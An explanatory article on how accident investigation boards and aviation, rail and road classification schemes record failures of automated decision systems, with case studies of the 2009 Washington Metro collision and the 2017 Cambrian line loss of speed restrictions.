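# How accident investigations classify failures of automated decision systems

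## How transport safety boards investigate and state causes

A transport safety board is a public body that investigates accidents to prevent new ones, separately from regulators, police and courts. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) covers aviation, rail, road, shipping and pipelines. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) covers aircraft, ships and trains, and Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) covers railways, metros and trams. After an investigation, the board publishes a report on what happened and why, and usually recommends changes.

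Many of the vehicles in these reports now carry an automated decision system, which computes an action or command from sensor readings or other inputs, using fixed rules or a trained model. Examples include controllers that keep trains apart and software that keeps a car in its lane. When such a system is involved in a crash, investigators have to describe its role. Engineers, regulators and statisticians then work from that description, often in its shortest version.

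### Why boards stand apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, adopted the first international standards for aircraft accident inquiries in 1951, as an annex to the Chicago Convention of 1944. The current edition, *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), states that the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

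Investigators depend on people whose information could be used against them, such as a pilot who pressed the wrong switch or an engineer who wrote a faulty rule. If a statement to an investigator can be used in a prosecution, later witnesses have good reason to keep quiet. ICAO therefore tells states to use cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions only for safety work, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely harm to future investigations.

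A report can state causes clearly without assigning blame. The ATSB research report *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* quotes a 1997 International Maritime Organization code that told investigators not to withhold causes merely because a reader might infer fault from them. The ATSB also distinguishes its work from the "just culture" inquiries that operators and regulators run. Those inquiries aim at safety too, but the people running them may judge whether someone's conduct was acceptable and impose sanctions.

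Boards need to be independent of the regulator because the regulator may have approved the design that went wrong. ICAO requires each state's investigation authority to be independent of its aviation authorities. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is not part of the Department of Transportation or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to its accident guidance for operators (NTSB, 2024). The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board used this independence in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026), which covers two crashes of Ford cars under partial automation, to fault the federal road safety regulator for missing a legal deadline on technology to prevent impaired driving.

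Under the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB report may serve as evidence in a civil suit for damages. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes a narrow exception by separating the Board's accident report, which contains the probable cause, from the investigator's factual report, which litigants may use. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* reports that one side in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology* argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible. The court still struck the report, along with the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The bar is useful to the board because it can name a manufacturer's design as a cause without deciding who pays damages.

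The separation is hardest to maintain when a crime is suspected. If a disaster was a criminal act, the NTSB hands the lead to local police or the FBI. Elsewhere, states that suspected unlawful interference have sometimes ended a safety investigation or handed it over entirely, and the safety report came late or never. In response, the ICAO Council amended Annex 13 in March 2026. The amendment, which applies from November 2028, offers states with a conflict of interest ways to keep an inquiry credible, such as delegating it to another country or inviting outside observers.

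### From notification to recommendation

An investigation begins with notification. When a foreign aircraft crashes, the country where it happened must notify the countries that registered, operate, designed and built it, without waiting for complete details. British railway companies are legally required to notify RAIB of accidents, and RAIB keeps inspectors on call at all hours. When deciding how to respond, it considers factors such as whether there is important evidence at the scene and whether the event fits a trend. Near misses are also reason to investigate. ICAO calls them "serious incidents", which differ from accidents only in their result, and states must investigate them if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg.

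Investigators next examine the wreckage and the recorders, over which ICAO gives the investigator-in-charge unrestricted control. Road investigators have much less to work with, and they can hardly trace a crash to a computer's command if no device recorded it. In the Ford cases, the NTSB found that without a federal requirement to record what partial automation is doing, critical information remained inconsistent and inaccessible to police, safety investigators, regulators and even carmakers.

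The company that built a flight computer knows it better than anyone at a safety board does. The NTSB therefore uses a party system, in which it designates outside organisations as parties to an investigation and draws on their experts. As the NTSB explains in *The Party System*, the FAA is a party by law. The board chooses all the others, solely for their technical knowledge, and excludes anyone in a legal or litigation position. A major air crash investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

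With about 400 employees, the board could not manage otherwise. (Its own figures for the load vary: about 1,200 aviation events and 60 others a year in the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, about 2,000 and 500 in its description of the party system.)

Under this arrangement, a manufacturer helps establish the facts about its own product. *Fly By*, by journalists at the Arnolt Center, questioned the independence of aviation investigations that rely so heavily on outside help, and put the investigative staff at fewer than 100 people. The NTSB defends the arrangement by separating fact-finding from analysis. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy, and those reports go into a public docket. NTSB staff then do the analysis and write the report without the parties. A party may still submit its own proposed findings of cause, but these also go into the public docket.

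International practice is less strict about keeping manufacturers out of the analysis. ICAO lets the countries of design and manufacture appoint advisers whom the manufacturer proposes. Participants may join deliberations on analysis, findings and causes, under the control of the investigator-in-charge and subject to local procedure. With software, investigators probably first depend on the manufacturer at the factual stage, because they need somebody to explain what the code was supposed to do before they can judge what it did.

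In the analysis, staff reconstruct the sequence of events and work out which of them mattered. They first present the results as findings, which are numbered conclusions that may or may not be included in the statement of cause. In large cases, the five board members debate the draft in a public meeting and vote on the cause. In other cases, an office director approves the report under delegated authority. The whole process usually takes 12 to 24 months.

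Boards issue recommendations at the end of an investigation, or earlier if the danger is pressing. The ATSB and its counterparts abroad cannot force anyone to adopt them. Under Annex 13, a state that receives a recommendation must report within 90 days what action it will take, or why it will take none.

### One cause or many

ICAO lets a state list an accident's causes, its contributing factors, or both. It defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and contributing factors as those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe.

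The NTSB ranks the causes of an accident. Its "probable cause" is a short formal statement of why the accident happened, and a "contributing factor" is a condition that helped bring the accident about but that the board does not name as the main cause. This ranking gives the public a plain answer, but the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argues that the word "cause" over-simplifies. It wants Annex 13 and final reports to use "contributing factors" instead.

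Australia's experience lends the pilots some support. Until 1983 the ATSB's predecessor in aviation ended its reports with a "cause". At a tribunal hearing that year it was criticised for listing a pilot's action as the only cause of an accident and omitting other causal factors. It switched to "significant factors", but the ATSB later admitted that investigators generally wanted near certainty before listing one. They could reach it for technical problems and pilots' actions, which were close in time to the crash, but rarely for weaknesses in organisations. They would presumably have had the same difficulty with a choice that a programmer made years before the flight.

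The present definition is looser. An event or condition is a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the accident would probably have been less severe, or another contributing factor would probably not have arisen. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines "probably" as a likelihood of 66% or more. The clause about other factors lets investigators reason one link at a time, for example from a shift roster to a tired officer, from the tired officer to a missed turn, and from the missed turn to a ship aground.

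A chain of causal links becomes less certain as it gets longer. If three links are independent and each has a 70% chance of being real, the chance that all three are real is about 34%. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) accepts this uncertainty because it wants to explain how an accident developed, not just its final event.

At the inquest into a fatal 2005 air crash near Lockhart River, Queensland, Australia's aviation regulator argued that the 66% threshold was too low. The coroner praised the investigation overall but doubted that anyone can gauge human behaviour so precisely, or that one standard should apply to every possible cause. The ATSB lists factors that miss the threshold as "other factors that increased risk", a label that covers both factors that probably did not contribute and those for which the evidence was inconclusive. It does not rank contributing factors, partly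 because readers might take the ranking for degrees of blame.

RAIB uses the word "cause" in a limited sense. Inspectors build a fault tree, a diagram that branches back from the accident to the events and conditions that could have produced it. They use it to identify an immediate cause, causal factors and underlying factors, as Charles (2024) describes in *Integration of a causal analysis process into RAIB*. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys, 21 October 2024* (2026) devotes at most a page to the immediate cause and about forty pages to the causal factors. One causal factor was that a train approached a passing loop too fast to stop with the grip available between wheel and rail. RAIB listed this alongside the other causal factors and identified underlying factors behind them all, which involved a range of organisations.

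### Broken parts and wrong designs

Whichever list a board uses, it still has to decide what kind of failure an automated system had. One kind is a component failure, in which a part stops doing what its designers meant it to do. For example, if the motion sensor for an office light burns out, the room stays dark when somebody walks in.

Now suppose the sensor works, but the light goes out while someone is sitting still and reading. The sensor detected no movement, so the timer ran down and the switch opened, as intended. Replacing the sensor would not help, because the designers wrongly assumed that no movement means nobody is there. This is a design error, meaning that the system does what its designers intended but the design is wrong for the situation.

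The Ford crashes resemble cases in which a working system reaches its limits more than cases in which a part fails. Each involved a stationary car ahead, highway speed and darkness, and the NTSB judged these circumstances "likely outside the capabilities" of the collision avoidance systems.

Some investigators' working models do not easily cover a control system that works exactly as designed but issues the wrong command. *Causal Analysis* (Stewart, 2017), presented at a RAIB seminar, describes a simple model in which an accident starts with an unsafe act, an inaction, or a mechanical, electrical or control system failure. One investigator using this model might stretch "control system failure" to include the wrong command, while another might look for the person who should have stepped in.

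The choice matters more as the account gets shorter, which happens in two steps. First, the board condenses its narrative into a statement of cause. In the Ford report, 92 pages of facts and analysis lead to about three pages of findings, and the two probable causes fit on one page. Then someone codes the accident for a database. According to IFALPA's *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), the data report sent to ICAO after an investigation includes an occurrence category, which is a code for the type of event, such as loss of control in flight.

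The algorithm's decision may be omitted either when the cause is stated or when it is filed under a category. An inspector could describe the office timer in full and then give the cause as "loss of lighting in an occupied room". If a clerk files that under electrical faults, the next researcher will look for burnt-out sensors, and if the clerk files it under "occupant failed to move", the researcher will look for careless readers.

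## The codes used to sort accidents by type and cause

Whoever classifies an accident must choose from a list of codes. Some lists sort accidents by what happened, such as a stall or a derailment, and others by why it happened, such as a worn part or a missed signal. It also matters who chooses the code. NTSB investigators code a US plane crash after months of work, a railway company codes its own derailments, and a police officer codes a car crash largely from what is visible at the roadside.

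An invented example shows the differences. Suppose a radar reports distances in metres, but the software's programmers assumed tenths of a metre, so the software takes a correct reading of 100 as ten metres. On an aircraft coming in to land, the autopilot cuts the power and raises the nose for touchdown while the aircraft is still 100 metres up. The pilots could take over, but they react late and the aircraft stalls. A freight train creeping towards a parked train brakes as hard as it can, and its rear wagons push the front ones off the rails. A car on a motorway with a lorry 100 metres ahead brakes hard, and the car behind runs into it.

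In all three cases the radar works and the software runs as its programmers wrote it, so the failure is a design error. A useful code would help later researchers trace the accident to the software, and a very good one would also show that the sensor worked.

### Occurrence categories in aviation

The main international list of accident categories for aviation comes from a joint team of ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, with experts from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' associations, regulators and safety boards. ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) has 36 categories, from bird strikes to turbulence. None is specifically for software or automation. There is also no category for pilot error in general, because the categories mostly describe types of event.

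The invented stall belongs partly under "system/component failure or malfunction (non-powerplant)", or SCF-NP, which covers "failure or malfunction of an aircraft system or component other than the powerplant" (the engines). This definition leaves some doubt about the autopilot, which didn't fail or malfunction the way a motor does. But according to a usage note, the category "includes errors or failures in software and database systems". A program can contain an error and still run as written, so on a natural reading the note covers design errors as well as crashed computers.

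Failures of automated systems share the SCF-NP code with many other problems, including parts that come off an aircraft in flight, failures due to poor maintenance, and false collision alerts from faulty equipment. ICAO refers to a finer list for sorting engine failures but mentions none for SCF-NP. Someone counting SCF-NP accidents therefore has to read the reports to tell a misread signal from a broken hinge.

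Some software errors fall under other categories. Engine control failures belong to the related category for powerplants, SCF-PP, whose notes do not mention software. A failed air traffic control computer goes under air traffic management, together with mistakes by controllers. If a pilot programs the navigation system incorrectly, the event counts as a navigation error.

The stall itself counts as loss of control in flight, or LOC-I, which the team defines as "loss of aircraft control while, or deviation from intended flightpath, in flight". The category includes all stalls, pilot-induced oscillations, and events in which someone set the flaps or onboard systems incorrectly. The definition requires no human mistake, although the name may suggest that a pilot mishandled the aircraft. ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation Data Definition Standard*, a 2013 version of the list for a European reporting system,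 includes a comment proposing to rename the category "Deviation from Intended Flightpath". That name would suit an aircraft carrying out a wrong command from its own computer.

A coder may give one accident several categories. If an engine fails and the crew then lose control, for example, the coder enters a code for each so that the record includes every relevant element. But if the failure of a system or component other than the engines (SCF-NP) makes the aircraft uncontrollable, the coder enters SCF-NP alone, without the code for loss of control in flight (LOC-I). If the failure is less severe but still leads to a loss of control, the coder enters both codes.

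In the invented case, the pilots could have lowered the nose and added power, so the accident gets both codes. If the autopilot had overridden everything they tried, the accident would get only SCF-NP. The more completely a computer takes control away from the crew, the less likely the accident is to count as a loss of control, so a researcher who studies only LOC-I accidents would miss the worst software failures. The rule also requires the coder to judge whether a crew could have kept control, which may be the point in dispute.

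An ICAO group reviews the categories for accidents to aeroplanes over 5,700 kg. According to a 2021 ICAO working paper, the group's members included the FAA, the NTSB, the European regulator and about eight people from major manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus. Manufacturers therefore take part in the coding as well as the fact-finding.

States can also report more to ICAO than an accident's category. The wider reporting taxonomy, which ICAO is updating, has separate lists for events, descriptive factors and explanatory factors. A state could use these lists to add detail about the autopilot's command, but anyone who counts accidents by category alone will not see that detail.

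### The NTSB's defining events and findings

The NTSB uses the same categories and can give each aircraft several. (The edition it posts with its data files, ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2013), differs from the 2017 revision only in notes about rotorcraft and exhausted batteries.) For ease of use, the NTSB picks one category as each aircraft's "defining event," as its *Annual Summary of US Civil Aviation Accidents* explains, and sorts its statistics by that event. The invented aircraft has two codes, SCF-NP and LOC-I. If the NTSB chooses loss of control as the defining event, the summary tables leave out the software, though the database still records it.

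The reasons for an accident go into another set of codes, which the NTSB calls findings. In the database, a finding is a coded line rather than a written conclusion. FAA's *Data Dictionary*, which describes the FAA's copy of the data, lists five levels for each line:

- category, which is broad, such as aircraft, personnel issues, environmental issues or organizational issues;
- subcategory, section and subsection, which narrow it down to a part, a task or a condition; and
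- modifier, which identifies what was wrong with the part, or who was involved.

Another field marks the line as a cause or a factor. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, every report has at least one cause, and the database does not rank multiple causes by importance.

The printed reports show shortened versions of these lines. After a helicopter lost a rotor blade in flight, the NTSB entered "Rotorcraft servo system - Fatigue/wear/corrosion" for the worn part and an organizational issue for the manufacturer, whose inspection criteria were insufficient. When another aircraft's wing broke under too much load, the NTSB coded the wing's main beam as "Capability exceeded" and added an organizational issue for the FAA. An investigator can record a failed part and, on a separate line, the organization whose decisions contributed to the failure.

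The codes include entries for autopilots. Part names largely follow a standard maintenance list, which has an entry for the autopilot's computer. "Design" is one of the modifiers.

For the invented crash, an investigator could enter the autopilot computer with "design" as the modifier, the manufacturer as an organizational issue, and the crew's late reaction as a personnel issue. These entries would cover most of what happened. They would not show directly that the radar worked properly, so a reader would have to guess this from the lack of a finding against it.

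Findings have also been less visible than defining events. The NTSB did not add them to its public accident dashboard until May 2026 (NTSB, 2026). Users can now filter accidents by cause as well as by defining event and phase of flight.

### Australia's groups and NASA's status field

The Australian scheme uses one hierarchy to classify both what happened and what kind of thing went wrong. The ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* has three levels, with six groups at the top. Operational occurrences "involve a human element", while technical ones relate to a failed component or system. Airspace covers events such as aircraft coming too close to each other, and infrastructure covers aerodrome and air traffic control facilities. The other two groups are environment, for weather and wildlife, and consequential events, such as diversions.

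The invented stall fits this scheme badly. "Loss of control" is an operational category, listed with hard landings and unstable approaches, even when a computer gave the command that led to it. If a category could belong to more than one group, the ATSB puts it in the more common one.

The technical categories for flight controls and for avionics (the aircraft's electronics) both require a "partial or complete loss of normal functioning". An autopilot that follows its program has arguably lost no function, so a coder would have to interpret that definition loosely to use either category. A coder unwilling to do that would be left with the operational category, and anyone who counted only the top-level groups would see an event with a human element. This supports the suspicion that automated decisions are hidden under human error rather than mechanical failure.

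The wording is broader for equipment on the ground. The infrastructure category includes "faults or deficiencies" in air traffic management and radar systems, and a system can be deficient while working as its designers intended. The same mistake about metres would therefore be easier to record if it occurred in a control tower's software than in an aircraft's.

The ATSB keeps its list of categories simple to improve the quality of the data. It includes a category only if people commonly report such events or if the events are rare but important. It could add a category for wrong automated commands if they met either condition.

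NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a database of voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the industry. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a field in each record for the status of the aircraft's components, with values such as "design problem", "failed" and "malfunctioning". This field separates broken parts from wrong designs, and the invented autopilot would be a design problem. The evidence for choosing a value is often weak, because a pilot who reports that an aircraft behaved strangely will often not know whether a sensor or the software was at fault.

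### US rail cause codes

On US railways, the company that had the accident chooses the code. It files a report with the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail safety regulator, with space for one primary cause and one contributing cause. The FRA covers the national network, and metros that do not connect to it report elsewhere. Its reporting guide sorts several hundred causes into five groups:

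- track, roadbed and structures, such as a broken rail;
- signal and communication, such as a signal that wrongly shows "proceed";
- mechanical and electrical failures, meaning faults in locomotives and wagons (often called equipment causes);
- human factors in train operation, such as excessive speed; and
- miscellaneous causes, such as weather, vandalism and collisions at level crossings.

Unlike the main aviation lists, this one has specific codes for errors in the design of a computer system and for errors in its configuration. Each code has two versions, one in the signal group for errors made by an outside vendor and one in the human factors group for all others. The invented derailment would count as a signal problem if the railway bought the software, and as a human error if its own engineers wrote it. A researcher can trace the accident to the software with either version, but a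 table of the five groups would put identical mistakes in different columns.

The railway might not pick either version. The wagons derailed because the train braked too hard, and the list also has codes for poor train handling and faulty brakes. A company that examined only the wagons and questioned only the driver would have little reason to choose a computer code. Other signal codes describe only the result. For example, a signal that wrongly shows "proceed" gets the same code whether the cause is a damaged circuit or faulty logic.

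### Critical reasons and police forms on the road

The most detailed national scheme for classifying road crashes in the United States comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, for which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, sent researchers to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, the researchers identified a "critical event" that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting out of its lane. They then assigned a "critical reason", which was the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash.

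The survey's researchers assigned each crash a single critical reason, tied to a driver, a vehicle, or the road and weather. Driver reasons include not noticing a hazard, misjudging a gap and falling asleep. Vehicle reasons are mostly failed parts, such as tyres, brakes or steering. The researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in about 94% of crashes and to a vehicle in about 2%. NHTSA warned that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a judgement of fault.

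The researchers could fill this single slot in two ways for the hypothetical motorway crash. If they chose the driver behind, they would record something like following too closely. If they chose the car in front, the nearest entry would be an unspecified vehicle failure, because the list has no entry for a car that brakes when it should not, even though its equipment is sound and its software works as the programmers intended. When NHTSA ran the survey, few cars had software that could brake for an obstacle on its own.

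Police forms cover far more crashes, with less evidence for each. Every state designs its own form, but NHTSA and state safety officials publish a voluntary model, the Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria. An officer who follows it records each driver's actions, such as speeding, and any vehicle defects that may have contributed to the crash, such as worn tyres or broken lights.

The 2017 edition of the model added fields for automation. The officer enters whether the vehicle has an automated system, what level of automation it offers, and what level was engaged when the crash happened. The levels run from 0, for no driving automation, to 5, for a car that can drive itself anywhere. At level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

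If a Level 2 system was controlling the hypothetical car, the officer can record that it was engaged. A researcher could then find the crash but would not learn whether the braking was a mistake. If the command came from an automatic emergency brake, the correct entry might be Level 0, because the standard scale does not count such brief interventions as driving automation. The officer can record the misread 100 metres only in the police form's written narrative, and only if they learn about it. Manufacturers must report some crashes separately under a federal order.

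## Train control failures: Washington Metro 2009 and the Cambrian line 2017

In Washington, D.C., in June 2009, electronic modules stopped detecting a stationary train, and an automatic controller drove the next train into it. In Wales in October 2017, a signalling system stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains, although investigators found no broken equipment. The Washington case involved both component failure and design error, while the Welsh case looks like a design error.

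### Track circuits and speed commands

According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the Washington Metro divides its lines into about 3,000 blocks of track. Each block forms a track circuit, which uses the rails to detect trains. A transmitter at one end feeds a coded audio-frequency signal into the rails. If the block is empty, the signal reaches a receiver at the other end, and an electronic module in a nearby control room energises a relay, which rises to indicate that the block is vacant. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal before it reaches the receiver. The relay then loses power and drops, indicating that the block is occupied.

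This arrangement is meant to be fail-safe, so that a component failure leaves the system in a safe state. If a cable breaks or a transmitter goes dead, no signal arrives, the relay drops and the block counts as occupied. Trains may then stop unnecessarily, but they do not collide. The opposite is a wrong-side failure, in which a signalling device fails dangerously, as when a track circuit shows "vacant" with a train on it. This should be very unlikely, because only a signal of the right frequency, code and strength will raise the relay.

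The automatic train control system uses these readings to compute a maximum speed for each train, based on the state of the blocks ahead, and sends that speed to the train through the rails. In automatic mode, the train accelerates and brakes by itself, and the operator only monitors it. In manual mode, the operator drives, but the system still enforces the maximum. Staff in the central control room cannot change these speed commands.

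The system sends commands only into blocks that show as occupied, and a train that receives no command defaults to 0 mph and stops. According to the NTSB, the algorithm does not use earlier block occupancy or earlier speed commands to calculate speeds. If the system stops detecting a train in one block and does not detect it in the next, the algorithm calculates speeds as if the track were empty.

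### The Fort Totten collision

On 17 June 2009, a crew from the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the Metro, replaced an impedance bond on a 738-foot (225-metre) track circuit near Fort Totten station. The bond passes the transmitter's signal into the rails. The new bond came from a different manufacturer than the modules in the control room. Those modules were of a 1970s design, and WMATA planned to replace them the following week. To make the relay rise reliably on empty track, the crew had to increase the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which was well within the equipment's design range.

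The higher power made an existing weakness in the modules dangerous. The transmitter's amplifier produced parasitic oscillation, an unwanted signal that an amplifier generates by itself. Pulses of this signal leaked into the receiver through metal cooling parts and the equipment rack. They occurred only while the transmitter was sending, so their timing matched that of the coded signal. A neighbouring module's amplifier strengthened them, and the receiver accepted them as the signal from the rails. The relay would therefore still rise even if a train completely diverted the real signal. The effect depended on the exact power setting. In later tests, the oscillation did not cause a loss of detection at either 30% or 60%.

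For five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. Each train lost its speed commands, slowed down, coasted into the next block and received commands again. The NTSB found no record that any operator had reported this. Brief losses of speed commands were common in heavy traffic, so operators had little reason to think anything was wrong.

On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 entered the block at about 25 mph. Its operator was driving manually, against WMATA's rules, and had slowed because of a train ahead. The train was moving too slowly to coast out of the block and stopped entirely inside it. Train 112 was following in automatic mode. Its speed command had dropped to 0 mph at 4:56:41 p.m., while the track circuits still detected train 214, and it had stopped. At 4:57:20 the command changed to 55 mph, and train 112 accelerated.

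Because the track curved, the operator of train 112 could not see the whole rear of train 214 until the two were 470 feet apart. She applied the emergency brake. The NTSB calculated that even if she had braked the moment train 214 came into full view, her train would have hit it at about 24 mph. Investigators estimated from the damage that the actual speed was 49 mph. The collision killed nine people, including the operator, and emergency services took 52 others to hospital.

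The NTSB concluded that the striking train's operator had no time to avoid the collision. It noted that people tend to trust automation that has worked reliably, and that the stop and restart would have looked routine to her. It also found that the struck train's operator did not cause the loss of detection by driving manually, since the circuit missed trains in both manual and automatic modes. His low speed explained why his train stopped inside the block when earlier ones had coasted through.

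Controllers at the operations centre received far too many alarms about faulty track circuits. Each week the software generated about 5,000 alarms for blocks that seemed occupied when no train was there and about 3,000 for blocks that seemed vacant when a train was present. WMATA classed these alarms as minor, so the software cleared them after 60 seconds if nobody responded. False readings also made more than 1,000 non-existent trains a week appear on the controllers' screens. To remove them, the software deleted, without raising an alarm, any train whose blocks had all shown as vacant for 30 seconds. This rule would also delete a real train that the track circuits had stopped detecting.

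### The test developed after Rosslyn

WMATA had encountered the problem before. On 7 June 2005, in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations, a track circuit failed to detect a train that had stopped. The next train was running in automatic mode, and its operator saw the stopped train and halted about 50 feet short of it. When the first train left, the second moved up into the same block, and the circuit failed to detect it too. The operator of a third train used the emergency brake and stopped about 20 feet short of the second.

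WMATA's engineers never found a definite cause. They suspected an electrical fault between two cables, but the circuit began working again when they cut a cable tie to examine them. They replaced every component, and one engineer kept the old modules in his office. In August 2009, investigators had those modules tested and found oscillation similar to that at Fort Totten. The engineer had seen noise on the peaks of the signal, but his spectrum analyser could not measure frequencies high enough to show the oscillation. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least October 1988.

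The engineers found a way to catch the fault without knowing its cause. To test a track circuit, a technician lays a shunt, a low-resistance connection that imitates an axle, across the rails and checks that the relay drops. The old procedure required one shunt, near the transmitter. The Rosslyn failure showed that a circuit could pass at both ends and still miss a train in the middle, so a bulletin of 19 June 2005 required a shunt in the middle too. When investigators tested the Fort Totten circuit after the collision, it detected a shunt at the transmitter end but missed one in the middle, so only the new test would have caught the fault.

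The crew leader who fitted the new bond said she had tested the circuit at three points, but the NTSB doubted that she had tested it in the middle. Technicians who did routine maintenance soon afterwards believed they needed only one shunt, near the transmitter. Investigators interviewed five technicians and a supervisor, and none of them knew of the 2005 bulletin, though all had worked for WMATA when it came out. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to WMATA, adds that employees had to sign for bulletins but that WMATA had no way of making sure they understood or followed them.

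After Rosslyn, WMATA's engineers had also written a program to search stored data for lost trains. It flagged any block that became vacant less than three seconds after the next block became occupied, because even a short train could not have cleared the first block so quickly. The engineers recommended running it monthly. Some managers later said they ran it weekly, but WMATA could find no records of this.

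### Was it a failure of the modules?

The NTSB's statement of probable cause has two numbered parts. The first is "a failure of the track circuit modules", which caused the control system to lose detection of train 214 "and thus transmit speed commands to train 112". The second is "WMATA's failure to ensure" that staff used the Rosslyn test throughout the system. The contributing factors include WMATA's lack of a safety culture, its poor maintenance and monitoring of the train control system, and the manufacturer's failure to provide a maintenance plan that would detect spurious signals.

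The statement of cause therefore includes the automated command, as the result of a failed part. This description is reasonable because the modules stopped showing correctly whether a block was occupied, while the speed calculation ran as designed on the reading it received. Another circuit had been failing to detect trains for more than a year and a half, and the failures stopped once WMATA replaced the modules.

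Investigators found no part that had simply worn out or broken. The relays worked within their specifications, and the power setting was a permitted one. Engineers knew that this type of amplifier was prone to oscillate, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had tested the modules for this kind of oscillation when they were new. In late 2009, WMATA tested 1,482 track circuits and found oscillation in the transmitters of 208. In another 82, it had spread to the receivers, but it was strong enough to need correction in only eight of those. A weakness in so many units looks more like a design error inside the modules than a component failure, though age may have made it worse.

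The control logic also kept no history of train positions. The NTSB acknowledged that without one, the system could not track trains and had limited ability to recognise false readings. Just before the collision, the system's data showed train 214 in one block, then in two, and then in none. A rule that assumed a train was still in its last known block until the next one detected it would have held train 112 at 0 mph. WMATA's program for finding lost trains already compared neighbouring blocks in a similar way, but only in stored data. Three weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged WMATA to check occupancy data in real time and generate alerts automatically.

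Fail-safe design protects only against the failures that designers foresee, and a 1980 study for WMATA that looked for ways trains might collide did not evaluate failures of the train control components at all. The original designers still had a reasonable case for relying on track circuits without a second check. They planned the system in the early 1970s on principles that railways had used for decades, under which no single failure should create danger. If track circuits really are fail-safe, a second check adds little. It could also stop many trains unnecessarily on a railway with thousands of false readings a week.

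"Failure of the modules" fairly describes what set off the collision, but it does not explain why one wrong reading was enough to cause it. The NTSB covered that in its analysis and recommended a full safety study of the train control system. Someone who read only the probable cause would learn that a part had failed and that a known test would have caught it, but not that the controller relied on a single source of detection. If they had to pick a rail cause code, they would probably choose one for faulty signal equipment.

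### How the Cambrian line lost its speed restrictions

The Cambrian lines in Wales have had a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System since 2011, so they do not need signals beside the track. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train limits on how far and how fast it may go. The driver sees the maximum speed on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces it. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes how signallers at Machynlleth enter temporary speed restrictions through a separate server, GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. In October 2017 there were seven restrictions, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

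Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself because a train had requested a stretch of track that it had earlier released and that the computer had since given to another train. The programmers had chosen a restart as the safe response to such conflicts, and restarts of this general kind happened 10 to 12 times a year. A restart cleared the memory that held the temporary restrictions. GEST was supposed to detect the restart and send the restrictions again.

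This time it did not, because part of its program had stopped running. The program had several threads, or parts that run side by side. One thread exchanged data with the radio block centre, another exchanged data with the signallers' screen, and a third, the Operation thread, carried data between those two threads. When the Operation thread stopped, the other two kept working, and automatic checks on their connections found nothing wrong. No automatic check covered the Operation thread itself.

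Before letting trains run again, signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list. The two matched, but the screen still showed the information from before the restart because the Operation thread sent it data only when something changed. The screen marked every restriction with a green flag, and the button for resuming service became active. Normal working resumed at about 23:19. RAIB's later tests showed that the stopped thread would have briefly produced an error message on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

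Unlike a track circuit, which indicates danger when there is no signal, the Cambrian system indicated that all was well when data was missing. If no new data reached the screen, the flags stayed green, and if no restrictions reached the radio block centre, it sent none to trains. RAIB's diagram of the sequence therefore ends in a "wrong side failure".

Passenger trains started at 07:17 the next morning. Three crossed the affected line, and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02, the fourth ran at about 80 km/h (50 mph) through a 30 km/h (19 mph) restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber. Its driver then told the signaller that the speed on his display did not account for temporary restrictions, according to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018). Drivers have to read weekly notices that list these restrictions, and the 30 km/h restriction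 had been in force since 2014. A signalling technician investigated and found that no train on the Cambrian lines was receiving any temporary restrictions.

No accident resulted, but in a statement accompanying RAIB's *Report 17/2019* (2019), Chief Inspector Simon French described the events as "potentially dangerous".

### A safety check with the same weakness

The European specification required the system's control of train speeds to meet safety integrity level 4, the highest of four levels. For random failures, this corresponds to one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. GEST met only level 2. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi STS), intended the signallers' check to make up the difference.

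This could work only if the screen received its information by a different route from the one GEST used to upload the restrictions. Both routes ran through the Operation thread, which made it a single point of failure. When the thread stopped, the restrictions disappeared and the screen could not reveal their loss.

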